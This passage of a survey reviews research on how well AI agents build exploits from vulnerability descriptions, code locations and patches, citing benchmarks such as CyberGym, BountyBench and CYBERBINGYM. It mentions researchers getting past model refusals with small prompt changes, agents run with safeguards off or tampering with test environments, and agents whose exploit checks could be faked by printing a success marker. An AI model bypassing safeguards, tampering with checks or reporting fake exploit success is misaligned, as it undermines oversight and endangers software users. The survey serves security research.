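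The system had much more than a description. It downloaded the advisory and the project's source code, then extracted the patch by comparing the vulnerable version with the fixed one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 analysed all of this and wrote both an exploit and a small test application containing the vulnerable package. It revised both until the exploit worked. In one attempt, the model "exploited" a bug it had added to the test application. To catch such cases, the system also ran each exploit against the patched package and rejected any that still worked.

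Weiss and Khayet had ten working exploits when they published, but they don't report how many flaws they tried. Because the system built its own targets, some of the ten may be closer to proofs of concept than to exploits that would work on a real installation. The test is good evidence that defenders can have very little time to install a published fix, but weak evidence about vague descriptions, because the researchers never ran the system without giving it the patch.

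CVE-GENIE, the other project, reproduced 428 flaws starting from their CVE records. Such records often link to a fix, and sometimes to an exploit, as Rohlf found. The total therefore doesn't show how many an agent could have exploited from the description alone.

### Which part of the description did the work?

A test that gives or withholds a whole description can't show which part the agent needed. NVD descriptions vary a great deal. The CVE-Bench entry for D-Tale, a tool for viewing data, includes the vulnerable version, the cause of the flaw, the faulty address on the server and the setting that fails to protect it. The entry for Tutor LMS, a WordPress plugin for online courses, mentions only a missing permission check in "multiple functions". Both count as one-day descriptions, although the first is close to a code location and the second is closer to a product-and-class hint.

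In some cases, a single detail in the description seems to have been decisive. The description of a flaw in Spin, a tool for building web applications, included which part of a request an attacker could manipulate. AutoGPT first corrected a mistake about which port to use, then used that detail to build a request that worked.

The ticketing system alf.io is a clearer example, because the same flaw appears in both of the 2024 studies. The flaw exposes a secret key to anyone who visits a certain address. The single agent exploited it when given the description. The team of agents had no description and never found the address, because nothing on the website mentioned it. According to Rohlf, the exploit appears to consist of requesting the address and reading the key from the reply. A rumour that included the address would therefore have given the team almost everything it needed, but with one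 that mentioned only a leaked key, the team would still have had to find the address. The successful agent could also search the web, so it may have got the address from a public exploit.

*AXE* (2026) tested a system on CVE-Bench with the kind of information a code scanner might report about a flaw's location, but without the advisory text, the patch or any public exploit. *CyberEvolver* lists its success rate as 30 per cent within five tries, against 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o with the NVD description. This suggests that a location may help more than a written explanation, but the comparison can't settle the question because AXE was a newer system and had the source code. To find out, researchers would have to test the same agent on the same flaws and add one detail at a time.

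## Experiments that add detail step by step

CyberGym allows such a test because Wang and colleagues prepared four amounts of help for each flaw, numbered Level 0 to Level 3.

### The same flaws with four amounts of help

From Level 1 upwards, the agent gets a description that is short (a median of 24 words) but detailed for its length. The crash trace at Level 2 gives a full code location, because it lists the functions the program was running when it failed, with their files and line numbers.

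In 2025, Wang and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could trigger the flaws at each level, using the open-source agent software OpenHands:

| CyberGym level | What the agent gets | Nearest disclosure level | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code and a running program | None | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a description | Between advisory and code location | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a crash trace | Code location | 13.1% |
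| 3 | The same, plus the fix and the corrected code | Patch | 17.1% |

The description made the largest difference, multiplying the success rate by 2.7. The trace and the fix each added about four percentage points. Even with the fix, GPT-4.1 failed on 83 per cent of the flaws, so finding the flaw can't have been its only serious difficulty. It also had to build a file that would pass the program's checks and reach the faulty code. At Level 1, GPT-4.1 succeeded 43.5 per cent of the time when the known triggering input was shorter than 10 bytes. When the input was longer than 100 bytes, as it is for about two-thirds of the flaws, the rate was 3 to 6 per cent.

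The description hardly reduced searching either. GPT-4.1 used about 32 search commands per flaw without it and 30 with it, perhaps because the description only helped it search in better places. The crash trace cut the number to 22.

The 3.5 per cent figure is an imperfect no-hint baseline. Even at Level 0, the agent's instructions mention a vulnerability to demonstrate, so the agent knows that a flaw exists, which it would not know in an ordinary code audit. That knowledge may have raised the score. The agent is also told to stop at the first crash, so if it hits a different flaw first, it never reaches the intended one, which lowers the score.

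Rumours usually concern new flaws, which a model can't have read about in training. CyberGym includes 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. GPT-4.1 triggered five of them without the description and eight with it. This is a smaller gain than on the full set, but with so few successes, the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also compared four models' results on older and newer flaws at Level 1 and found no statistically significant difference.

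### The descriptions that CyberGym left out

Level 1 is weaker evidence about rumours because Wang and colleagues filtered out most of the vague descriptions. They used GPT-4.1 as the filter and gave it examples of what to reject. One was a developer's note that read "Fix illegal memory access". The only detail in another was that a change avoided a double free (releasing the same memory twice) in something called RMF. These notes contain about as much information as a product-and-class hint.

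Such notes seem to be common. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test in which a similar filter removed about half of the candidate flaws. Some of these failed because the note covered several unrelated changes, so the share of vague notes must be below half.

One description that passed the filter concerns GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program with about two million lines of code. It names the faulty function and the missing check for a minimum length in one kind of data block. GPT-4.1 searched for the function's name, found a sample file in the right format among the project's tests, and triggered the flaw on its second try.

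CyberGym contains 30 flaws in GraphicsMagick, so a rumour of "a memory error in GraphicsMagick" would fit most of them. A rumour that included the image format would probably have led the agent to the right source file, even without the function name. CyberGym does not test agents with either level of detail.

The filter let a few vague descriptions through. Experts checked 150 of the flaws it had kept and judged that six of the descriptions lacked the information needed to locate the flaw. If the rest of the set is similar, about 60 of the 1,507 descriptions are vague. Anyone who has already run an agent at Level 1 could identify those 60 and score the agent's results on them separately. This would give a first test of how well agents work from vague hints without running the agent again.

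### Scores above 90 per cent

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best agents triggered about 20 per cent of the flaws at Level 1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9 per cent on the full set, and OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached 22.0 per cent on a random sample of 300. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. Several companies have since claimed more than 90 per cent. TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* reports 97 per cent for a system that uses Claude Opus 4.6 as its main model, more than 12 points ahead of the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.

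Most published scores, almost certainly including the 97 per cent, are for Level 1, where the agent has the code and the description. All CyberGym scores count triggered flaws, not working exploits.

A system that triggers 97 per cent of the flaws from a short description can gain at most three percentage points from the crash trace and the patch together. In 2025, the same extra detail nearly doubled GPT-4.1's success rate. The best agents now seem to trigger memory flaws in open-source programs almost as often with a description that includes a rough location as they would with the patch. The patch might still save them time or money, which success rates don't measure.

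Both companies sell AI security products, and TrendAI wants readers to conclude that the system around the model matters more than the model. But the argument doesn't depend much on the 97 per cent, since further detail could raise Mythos Preview's score by at most about 17 points. The true limit may be lower, because depthfirst found that some failures at Level 1 came from faults in the test, such as descriptions that didn't match the fix. depthfirst also warns against reading much into the difference between 90 and 95 per cent.

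### Frontier models without a description

Companies publish far fewer scores for Level 0. The best evidence on how newer models do without a description comes from Shi and colleagues, whose test contains 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects. The agent gets only the code and the tools to build it. It has to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and fix the code without breaking the developers' own tests. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code. Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and, except in the last row below, $10:

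| Model | Triggered some flaw | Found and fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 26.2% |

The right-hand column is the better baseline for a rumour about one particular flaw. It slightly understates how often the agents found that flaw, because they also had to fix it, but fixing was the easier part. The same models wrote a working fix for 83 to 87 per cent of the flaws when Shi and colleagues gave them the trigger and the crash log.

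Without a description, Opus 4.6 found and fixed the intended flaw about a quarter of the time. TrendAI's system, built mainly on the same model, triggered 97 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym when given descriptions. The two tests draw on the same source of past flaws, though not on identical sets. TrendAI built its system for this kind of work, while Shi and colleagues used Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, so the difference in software probably explains some of the 71-point gap. The description still looks valuable unless that difference explains nearly all of it.

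The other column, which counts runs that triggered any flaw, matters more to an attacker who wants any way in. GPT-5.4 triggered some flaw in two-thirds of its runs, and in most of those it had apparently found a different flaw from the intended one. In some of these cases, it may instead have triggered the intended flaw because the fix was too shallow to stop the original trigger. The test also uses old versions of programs, which are easier targets than current ones because they contain flaws that developers have since fixed. When Wang and colleagues ran the older GPT-5 on 1,748 programs built from up-to-date code, it produced 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 previously unknown flaws.

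A public description of one flaw can also help an attacker's agent find a neighbouring flaw that nobody has announced or fixed. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed programs in which the described flaw was supposed to have been fixed. These inputs exposed nine previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of the programs and 18 incomplete fixes.

The success rate without a description depends heavily on the budget. Removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6's score on the intended flaw from 15.7 to 26.2 per cent. On an earlier set of 615 flaws, GPT-5.2-Codex found and fixed some flaw in 4.4 per cent of runs with a $1 budget and in 20.7 per cent with $10. Starting again was less useful. Shi and colleagues note that an agent that failed once usually repeated its mistakes and failed again unless it got feedback on what had gone wrong.

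This test is supposed to withhold the description of the flaw, but one passage in the paper says successful agents began by reading "the vulnerability description". The wording may be left over from CyberGym. The passage concerns runs with Claude Opus 4.5, which found and fixed the intended flaw only 7.6 per cent of the time under the $10 limit, and such a low score is more plausible if the agent had no description.

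BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* gives a more recent figure for web software. Its agents attack 100 private practice targets without source code or hints, and a target counts only if the agent completes all four stages of an attack. In the results of 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 targets. That is far below GPT-5.3-Codex's 90 per cent on CVE-Bench, perhaps because the BB Arena targets require several steps in sequence and information about them can't have been in the models' training data.

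### From a class name to a full report

A test that reveals only the class of a flaw comes closer to a rumour. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) included such a test, using 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. Outside researchers had found these flaws and earned bug bounties of $10 to $30,485 for reporting them. The agents had the source code, its history and a running copy of the system. Zhang and colleagues varied what the agents knew about the flaw across four levels: nothing, its CWE class, the class and the title of the bounty report, or the full report.

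Some steps add much more information than others. One of the flaws is in Lunary, a platform for building AI applications, where any user could delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. An agent given only the vulnerability class would know that some permission check is missing or faulty, but it would have to go through everything a user can do in Lunary to find where. The bug report's title was "idor bug to delete any org project in lunary-ai/lunary", where IDOR is the usual abbreviation for this kind of missing ownership check. The title names the action and the data it affects, which is roughly what an advisory would provide. The full report adds the file, the line numbers and the steps to reproduce the problem, so it gives the agent the code location and most of what it needs to trigger the flaw.

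OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model did best when agents had no information about the flaws, succeeding on five of 40 tasks (12.5 per cent) within three attempts. The same agent exploited 47.5 per cent when it had the details of a flaw. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the details, at 67.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often when given more information, and that the gaps between agents also widened. They expected the low-information settings to distinguish between agents only once models improved. This suggests that the 2025 agents all scored close to the bottom of the scale when given a class name. But the test had 40 flaws, each worth 2.5 percentage points, so a class name that helped with one or two would be hard to tell apart from luck.

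The two ends of the scale also involve different tasks. An agent given no information could succeed by exploiting any known flaw in that version of the system, or by causing certain kinds of damage, such as making the server unavailable. An agent given the details had to produce one specific effect, but it also received whatever else it needed. In the Lunary task, this included the identifier of the project to delete, which an attacker might have needed a separate flaw to learn. The 35-point gain for Codex is therefore not due only to reading a report.

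Models in these comparisons may also remember old flaws. *ZeroDayBench*, a 2026 test, addresses this by asking agents to find and patch 22 new critical flaws in open-source code. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do this reliably on their own. Models from the same period also scored low in CyberGym-E2E, where GPT-5.2-Codex found and fixed the intended flaw 6.5 per cent of the time. But an agent that fails to write a correct patch might still be able to write an exploit, so *ZeroDayBench* is only indirect evidence about attackers.

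### When the agent knows the exact lines

The scanner-style hint in *AXE* gives a web flaw's CWE class and the file and line range that contain it. One part of the system plans an attack, another reads the source code to answer the planner's questions, and a third tries the attack on a running copy of the application. If the attack fails, the system revises its plan.

The researchers ran it on the 40 flaws in CVE-Bench and compared it with simpler agents. All had five attempts:

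| Agent | What it had | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Existing black-box agents | The running application only | 10% (4 of 40) |
| A single agent | The application, source code, class and exact lines | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| The full AXE system | The same as the single agent | 30% (12 of 40) |

The information seems to have mattered less than the agent's design. Adding the source code, the class and the exact lines brought three more successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing the work among specialised parts brought another five. The black-box agents had no source code, so the comparison also can't separate the hint's contribution to the first gain from that of being able to read the program.

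Even the full system failed on 28 flaws whose exact lines it was given. *AXE* attributes most of the failures to misunderstanding what the flaw allowed or missing a condition the attack required. An agent given the location of a web flaw may still fail to work out which page leads to it, what account the attack needs or what the attack could gain.

A location like this contains far more information than a rumour. In the Larkspur example, it would narrow 2,000 functions to one and confirm that this function has a flaw of a known class. An outsider could rarely obtain such a location during an embargo. The researchers worked out the locations by hand from patches, advisories and public exploits, most of which appear only when the embargo ends or later. The 30 per cent is therefore closer to an estimate of what agents could do with a leaked internal bug report than with a rumour.

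A rough location may sometimes be enough. Outside the benchmark, the researchers gave the system warnings from Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for suspicious patterns. The system used several imprecise warnings to confirm a known flaw. From a separate warning, it built a working exploit for a flaw that the developers had fixed without announcing it. This is a single case study, but anyone can run a scanner. An attacker with a vague hint could use one to list candidate locations and have an agent test them.

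Models also differ in how much exact code helps them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the eight models that recognised the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's test also proposed plausible attacks, although none found the method Mythos Preview had used to fit its attack into a very small space. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, the open model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole publicly described attack in a single run. Another open model, Qwen3 32B, had recognised the FreeBSD flaw but judged the OpenBSD code safe. The models only had to give written answers about the code, not produce an exploit that ran.

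### More context, judged on paper

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, use the finest scale of all. The researchers, most of them at the network company Cisco, compared 17 models and defined six levels of context:

| Level | What the model gets | Nearest disclosure level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CVE description | Varies from a product-and-class hint to nearly a code location |
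| 2 | Level 1 plus the CVE identifier | The same |
| 3 | Level 2 plus data from the NVD | The same, with more about class and severity |
| 4 | Level 2 plus GitHub's security advisory | Advisory |
| 5 | Level 2 plus both | Advisory |
| 6 | Level 5 plus related material from GitHub | Advisory or above, depending on the material |

The second level helps test whether a model is relying on memory. An identifier contains no technical information about the flaw, so a model that writes a better exploit after seeing it is probably recalling something it read in training. This is plausible here because the reference exploits come from Exploit-DB, a public collection.

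The study can't show how much context an agent needs to build a working exploit, though, because nobody ran the exploits. Each model wrote a summary and a draft exploit from a single prompt. Another language model then marked the draft on eight criteria, including correctness, safety and whether someone else could reproduce it. A draft can score higher on all eight and still fail on the real program because of one wrong address or a missing login step. Richer context could also raise the marks by helping the model describe a broken exploit more convincingly.

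Chen and colleagues also report that, in early tests with simple prompts meant to get round the safeguards, OpenAI's o3 refused to help about 40 per cent of the time and GPT-5 more than 82 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, refused less than 10 per cent of the time after small changes to the prompt. If a model refuses more often when a prompt contains a detailed advisory, its score could fall as the information improves. A fair test would count refusals separately at each level of detail.

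### Where results are missing

The table sorts the main results by what the agent knew. The middle column counts inputs that trigger a flaw, and the right-hand column counts exploits that achieve some further effect.

| What the agent knows | Flaw triggered | Flaw exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the particular flaw | 3.5% (Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1); 16% to 26%, including a fix (Shi and colleagues, 2026 models) | 12.5% (Zhang and colleagues, best agent); 10% (black-box agents in *AXE*); 22% (BB Arena, best model) |
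| Existence notice, naming only the product | **No separate test** | **No separate test** |
| Product and class | **No test** | Zhang and colleagues only, with 2025 models |
| Product and feature, but not the class | **No test** | **No test** |
| Advisory or CVE description | 9.4% (Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1) to 97% (TrendAI), usually with a rough location | 12.5% (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) to 88.0% (Liang and colleagues) |
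| Code location | 13.1% (Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1) | 17.5% to 30% (*AXE*) |
| Patch | 17.1% (Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1) | 18 of 41 browser flaws (Lee and Brumley, Mythos Preview) |
| Trigger, or a full report with steps | Already supplied | 17% (*ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview); up to 67.5% (Zhang and colleagues) |

The right-hand column doesn't rise steadily because the targets range from web applications to browsers and operating systems. Only the four GPT-4.1 results in the middle column compare the same agent on the same flaws at several levels.

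These experiments don't measure the effect of an existence notice separately, because even the tests that provide no information reveal that there is a flaw. An agent in CyberGym or BountyBench knows that its program is worth attacking, which is what a real attacker would learn from an existence notice. To measure the effect, researchers would have to mix vulnerable programs with fixed ones and announce the flaw in only half of the runs. They would also have to let the agent decide when to give up, to see whether the notice made it persist.

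The missing row for features may matter more, because people who pass on a rumour are likely to mention what the flaw is about, such as file downloads or image parsing, without knowing its CWE class. Madhavapeddy's agents worked from a rough idea of this kind. In the Larkspur example, naming the feature saved far more than naming the class. BountyBench tests the class by itself but adds the feature only through the report's title, which often reveals much more.

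The best agents of early 2026 found the intended memory flaw in open-source programs about a quarter of the time without a description, and the best systems now trigger more than 90 per cent of such flaws when given a description that includes a rough location. A rumour should produce a success rate somewhere between these rough limits. No result in the table shows where in that range a feature name alone would fall. Researchers could test this on the existing CyberGym programs by cutting each 24-word description down to the name of a feature.

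## Experiments that give the agent the patch

Once developers publish a patch, an attacker no longer has to rely on a description. Several experiments give agents the patch, and some vary whether the agent also gets a written description, to see how much the description helps when the patch is available.

### How patch diffing works

In an open-source program, an attacker can read the changed lines directly. With closed-source software, the attacker has only two compiled versions, and compilers can rearrange much of a program even when its logic has barely changed. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from a firm that did this work a couple of times a month, divides it into five steps:

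1. Find the differences in logic, using a tool that ignores changes of layout, and pick out the ones that matter.
2. Work out which values make the new code behave differently from the old.
3. Build a file or network message that carries those values through the rest of the program to the faulty code.
4. Turn the resulting error into control of the program.
5. Adapt the exploit to each version worth attacking.

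In the author's experience, getting an input to the faulty code was the hardest part, and taking control could add several days.

A fix usually contains more information than an advisory. Larkspur's advisory would mention the download page and the effect. The fix might add one line, just before the program opens a file, that refuses any path leading outside the album folder. That line shows which function is faulty and which condition was missing, and the old version accepted every path that the new line refuses. The fixed program also helps with testing, because an input that works on the old version and fails on the new one has probably hit the right flaw.

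People have used patches to get around vague announcements before. The researchers who found the Windows flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to release any details. The Errata post recounts how its author, who was then writing attack signatures for a security product, compared the patched program with the old one and built a proof of concept from the difference.

### Exploits from patches in 2008

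In 2008, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work without an AI model. Developers often fix a flaw by adding a check, so the system looked for new checks. It then wrote a formula for the inputs that would reach a check and fail it, used a solver to find such an input, and tried that input on the old program.

Their running example is a program that takes a number from the user, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so a sum of 2³² or more wraps round to a small number and the program reserves too little memory. The fix checks that the sum is larger than the original number. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs fail this check. The check specifies exactly which inputs these are, whereas random guessing would almost never find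 one.

The method produced exploits for all five Microsoft programs in the study, usually within minutes. The fastest took 28 seconds, including the comparison of the two versions. But Brumley and colleagues defined an exploit as any input that broke a chosen safety rule. One exploit froze the computer, and another read files from protected folders on a web server. The other three crashed the program at first and took control of it only after repeated launches.

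Errata Security objected that these were not working exploits, and that the system had automated only the second and quickest of the five steps. This objection is largely fair. For one flaw, the researchers began by recording Internet Explorer opening a valid page that already called the vulnerable function, so they had done much of the hardest step themselves. But the file-reading exploit achieved an attacker's goal without further work. Like an exploit for Larkspur's flaw, it needed no control over memory.

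### Compiled programs, with no source or description

Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CYBERBINGYM*, asked agents to do nearly all of this work themselves. Their benchmark has 100 past flaws, mostly memory errors, from 53 open-source projects. An agent gets only compiled copies of the old and new versions, with function and variable names removed. It has no source code or description, and it can't search the web. The median program contains 2,794 functions. The median update changed 1,003 lines of source code across about 30 files, so much of the difference between versions is probably unrelated to the flaw.

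Two separate checks measure success. To show that it has recovered the flaw, the agent submits an input that must make the old version fail but not the new one. A grader runs the input on hidden copies of both versions built with sanitizers. To show that it has an exploit, the agent must attack another machine running the old version and bring back a freshly generated secret, which it can read only by running commands there.

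An agent might obtain the correct secret without exploiting the vulnerability, so Wijayadi and colleagues read the logs. They rejected secrets obtained by tampering with the test environment or by using a feature of the program that already lets users run commands.

They tested three coding agents with the models' safeguards switched off:

| Agent and model | Flaw recovered | Exploited | Average cost per task |
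|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 |

Codex spent about $2,800 on the 100 tasks, about $140 per exploit. Its 20 per cent success rate overstates how often it exploited the flaw that the patch fixed, because an exploit could use any flaw in the old program. In 13 of the 20 successes, the patch led Codex directly to the flaw it exploited. In the other seven, the patch only influenced the search, and in four of those Codex had judged the patched flaw too weak and looked for a better one. A model classified the exploits from the logs, so these counts are approximate.

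The recovery figures may also be a little high. The grader checks that only the old version fails, but not that the intended flaw caused the failure. Each update contains many other changes, so some agents may have triggered a different bug that the developers fixed in the same update.

The programs in the main test also lacked several standard defences. Codex had exploited 20 of them, but when Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt those 20 with the defences switched on, it exploited only two. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because Codex doesn't succeed on the same tasks every time. In a separate test with three runs on each of 20 tasks, an average run succeeded on 11.7 per cent of the tasks, while 25 per cent were solved at least once.

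### Does a description help an agent that has the patch?

Wijayadi and colleagues ran two tests to see how the information given to the agent affected its results. In one they withheld the patched program, and in the other they added a written description to the two compiled versions of the program.

| Information added | Agent | Tasks | Recovered, without → with | Exploited, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
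| Patched program | Codex | 20 | 11 → 18 | 2 → 5 |
| Description | Codex | 50 | 45 → 43 | 12 → 10 |
| Description | Kimi | 50 | 32 → 35 | 0 → 1 |

Codex's exploit rate rose from 10 to 25 per cent when it had the patched program, but that is a difference of only three tasks. The case most favourable to the patch is that Codex kept both its original exploits and added three. Even then, if the patch made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to go either way, so all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The gain in recovered flaws is stronger evidence, because chance would produce a gap that wide between 2 and 7 times in 100, depending on how many tasks changed in each direction.

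In one case, comparing the old and patched programs showed that the fix recalculated a memory address after a buffer had grown. Codex then found the outdated address in the old version and exploited it. Without the patched program, Codex searched broadly but got no further.

The description's effects are too small to distinguish from luck. Even if every result that changed had changed in the same direction, chance alone would produce Codex's two-task drops half the time and Kimi's three-task gain a quarter of the time. But the test doesn't show that descriptions are useless either. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95 per cent range of −20 to +12 percentage points for the change in Codex's exploit rate, and −12 to +24 for the change in Kimi's recovery rate. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower because both runs used the same tasks. These results rule out anything like the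 80-point gain that GPT-4 got from CVE descriptions in 2024, but a gain of 10 points remains possible.

The description clearly helped on some individual tasks. In one, a graphics program left some pixels of an image layer uninitialised. The description named the relevant setting, and Codex went to the right code and triggered the flaw. Without the description, it explored unrelated image formats first, and its final input also crashed the fixed version. Codex didn't produce an exploit in either case.

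The other concerned the compression program Zstandard. The description mentioned an old decompression routine that copied too much data into a fixed space, and Kimi used this clue to build its only exploit, in 2.6 hours and for $9.39. Without the description, Kimi pursued other theories for 10.7 hours, spent $56.30 and didn't even trigger the flaw. Across all 50 tasks, however, Kimi's average cost was slightly higher with descriptions than without.

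Both descriptions contained far more detail than a rumour would. The benchmark also has no runs in which an agent gets the description and the old program but not the patched one. Someone who hears about a flaw in closed-source software during an embargo would be in that position.

A larger experiment found that a written description does help agents, at least with the Linux kernel. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code of 100 kernel fixes, along with each fix's commit message, the note that developers attach to a change. All the flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits, so each was known to be exploitable. An agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the flaws with the message and 39 without it.

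The agent succeeded on 23 flaws only when it had the message and on six only when it didn't. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. For comparison, when Pu and colleagues repeated the original test unchanged, the agent succeeded on 11 flaws only in the first run and on seven only in the second.

They also sorted the messages by how much they revealed:

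| What the commit message contains | Fixes | Triggered with message | Triggered without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acknowledgement of a flaw that someone could trigger | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| An acknowledgement, but no steps to trigger it | 79 | 44 | 29 |
| Steps to trigger the flaw | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Most of the difference comes from the messages in the middle row. They contained no instructions, but many gave some explanation of the problem, which the agent would otherwise have had to work out from the changed lines.

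This can be difficult in the kernel. In one case, both the message and the code referred to one kind of object while the memory error affected another, and every agent tested on that flaw failed to trigger it. The agents also could run only the old version of the kernel, whereas those in the compiled-program test could check their theories against the fixed version. A description may be more valuable to an agent that can't make that check.

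### Linux updates that agents could partly explain

*Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, May 2026) tested whether an agent could work out what an ordinary security update had fixed. The test used 20 Ubuntu Linux security updates and five controls that contained no security fix. A standard tool compared the old and new compiled programs, and another component ranked the changed functions. GPT-5.5 then received extracts from the highest-ranked functions and wrote a report on the likely flaw. It could see the package names but had no advisory, source patch or web access.

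The agent located a relevant security fix in 10 of the 20 updates and gave an acceptable cause in 11. It correctly reported no flaw in any of the five controls, even though one contained 727 changed functions.

In seven of the ten failures, the model never saw the relevant function. In six of these, the function was missing from the list of candidates, and for at least four of the six, the tool had reported no changed functions at all. In the seventh, the function was on the list but the system failed to extract its code. The model saw the right function in the other 13 updates and located the fix in ten of them. The overall success rate of 50 per cent therefore reflects the software that prepared the evidence more than it reflects the model.

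The agent triggered no crashes and built no exploits. David and Gervais had forbidden it to write attacks and allowed only small tests from fixed templates, so this is weak evidence about what an attacker's agent could do. Two of the tests, both for the network traffic viewer tcpdump, made the old and new versions behave differently. Other updates added limits that a small test could hardly reach. For the XML library Expat, the agent identified the correct type of flaw, but 41 test inputs produced no difference between the versions.

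Ubuntu often combines several fixes in one update, sometimes with many ordinary changes. One tcpdump update changed 496 functions, and the relevant ones never reached the model. Combining changes makes the patch harder to read, but it is a side effect of how distributions package software, and attackers can avoid it by reading the individual source changes if those are public.

### Public fixes that precede the advisory

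For an open-source project, the fix often becomes public before users can install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, studied 18 security fixes in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The median fix was in Mozilla's public repository for 19 days before a release included it.

The agents received the changed code, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating, but no advisory. Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour. At that speed, an attacker who started when the fix appeared would have had an exploit 18 days before the corrected version of Firefox came out.

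The experiment used the JavaScript engine by itself, which made the attacker's job easier, since an attack on a user's computer would also have to escape the browser's other protections. But Xiao and colleagues made the job harder by removing the regression test, which developers add to make sure a bug doesn't return. Such a test often contains an input that triggers the flaw, and an attacker could read it in a public repository.

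They also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, giving the agents compiled programs, function names, a list of differences and Microsoft's advisory. Mythos Preview used eight of the flaws to gain full control of the system, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. An attacker can therefore use a patch without the source code, but Microsoft at least releases the patch and the advisory on the same day.

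Some developers try to hide the purpose of a public security fix by giving it an uninformative title. Pu and colleagues' results suggest this offers little protection once someone suspects the change fixes a security flaw. The agent triggered the flaws behind six of the 13 fixes whose messages didn't indicate that a flaw could be triggered. With so few fixes, the true rate could be much higher or lower, but it is clearly not close to zero.

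In all these tests, the researchers had already picked out the relevant change. A real attacker has to notice it among many others. *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* describes a system that the security researcher Spaceraccoon built to do this. It watches ten open-source projects and asks a model whether each new change fixes a vulnerability, which is easier to answer than whether a whole program contains one. In three months, it produced 152 findings, of which 41 were false alarms. It identified 35 flaws before their CVE records appeared, on average two days earlier and in one case almost 27 days earlier. It costs about $5 a week to run.

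CVE records often appear after the advisory, so the system may not have been ahead of the advisory in all 35 cases. Spaceraccoon also doesn't report how many security fixes the system missed. Some commit messages made the task trivial by including a CVE identifier, and most of the false alarms came from changes without a helpful message. An uninformative title may therefore delay an attacker, but someone with an agent can easily investigate a few false alarms.

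A rumour makes a flaw much easier to find. Someone who hears that a project has a flaw in its file downloads can look through recent changes to that feature, and if the rumour includes the commit identifier, they can read the entire patch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Mythos Preview, given a CVE identifier and a commit identifier, built an exploit that gave it full control of a Linux system in under a day and for less than $2,000.

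PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, argues that a patch in a public repository "effectively becomes the advisory". A patch is usually more useful to an attacker than an advisory. Developers who publish a fix several days before a deliberately vague notice have already disclosed the flaw to anyone watching the code. The notice then hides details mostly from the users who need to install the update. Because the fix reveals the flaw, an exploit for an open-source library such as cohttp is good evidence that a vague description is enough only if the agent that built it had no access to the fix.

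## How many generated exploits really work

All the success rates so far depend on a check that decides whether an exploit works. In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) showed that a reasonable-looking check can fail badly. They had AI agents write PoCs from CVE descriptions, inspected the PoCs by hand and judged 71.5 per cent invalid.

### An audit of exploits that had passed

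Gezgin and colleagues built PoC-Gym and ran it on 20 known flaws in Java projects with three models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b. The agent got the project's source code, the CVE description, a description of the flaw's CWE class and a goal that a model had written for that flaw. In some runs it also got a trace, which is a route a code scanner had found from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation. The agent could revise its exploit up to ten times.

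PoC-Gym accepted any program that finished without an error and printed a success marker. In runs with a trace, the program also had to reach the trace's final operation. But the agent wrote the program, so it also chose when to print the marker.

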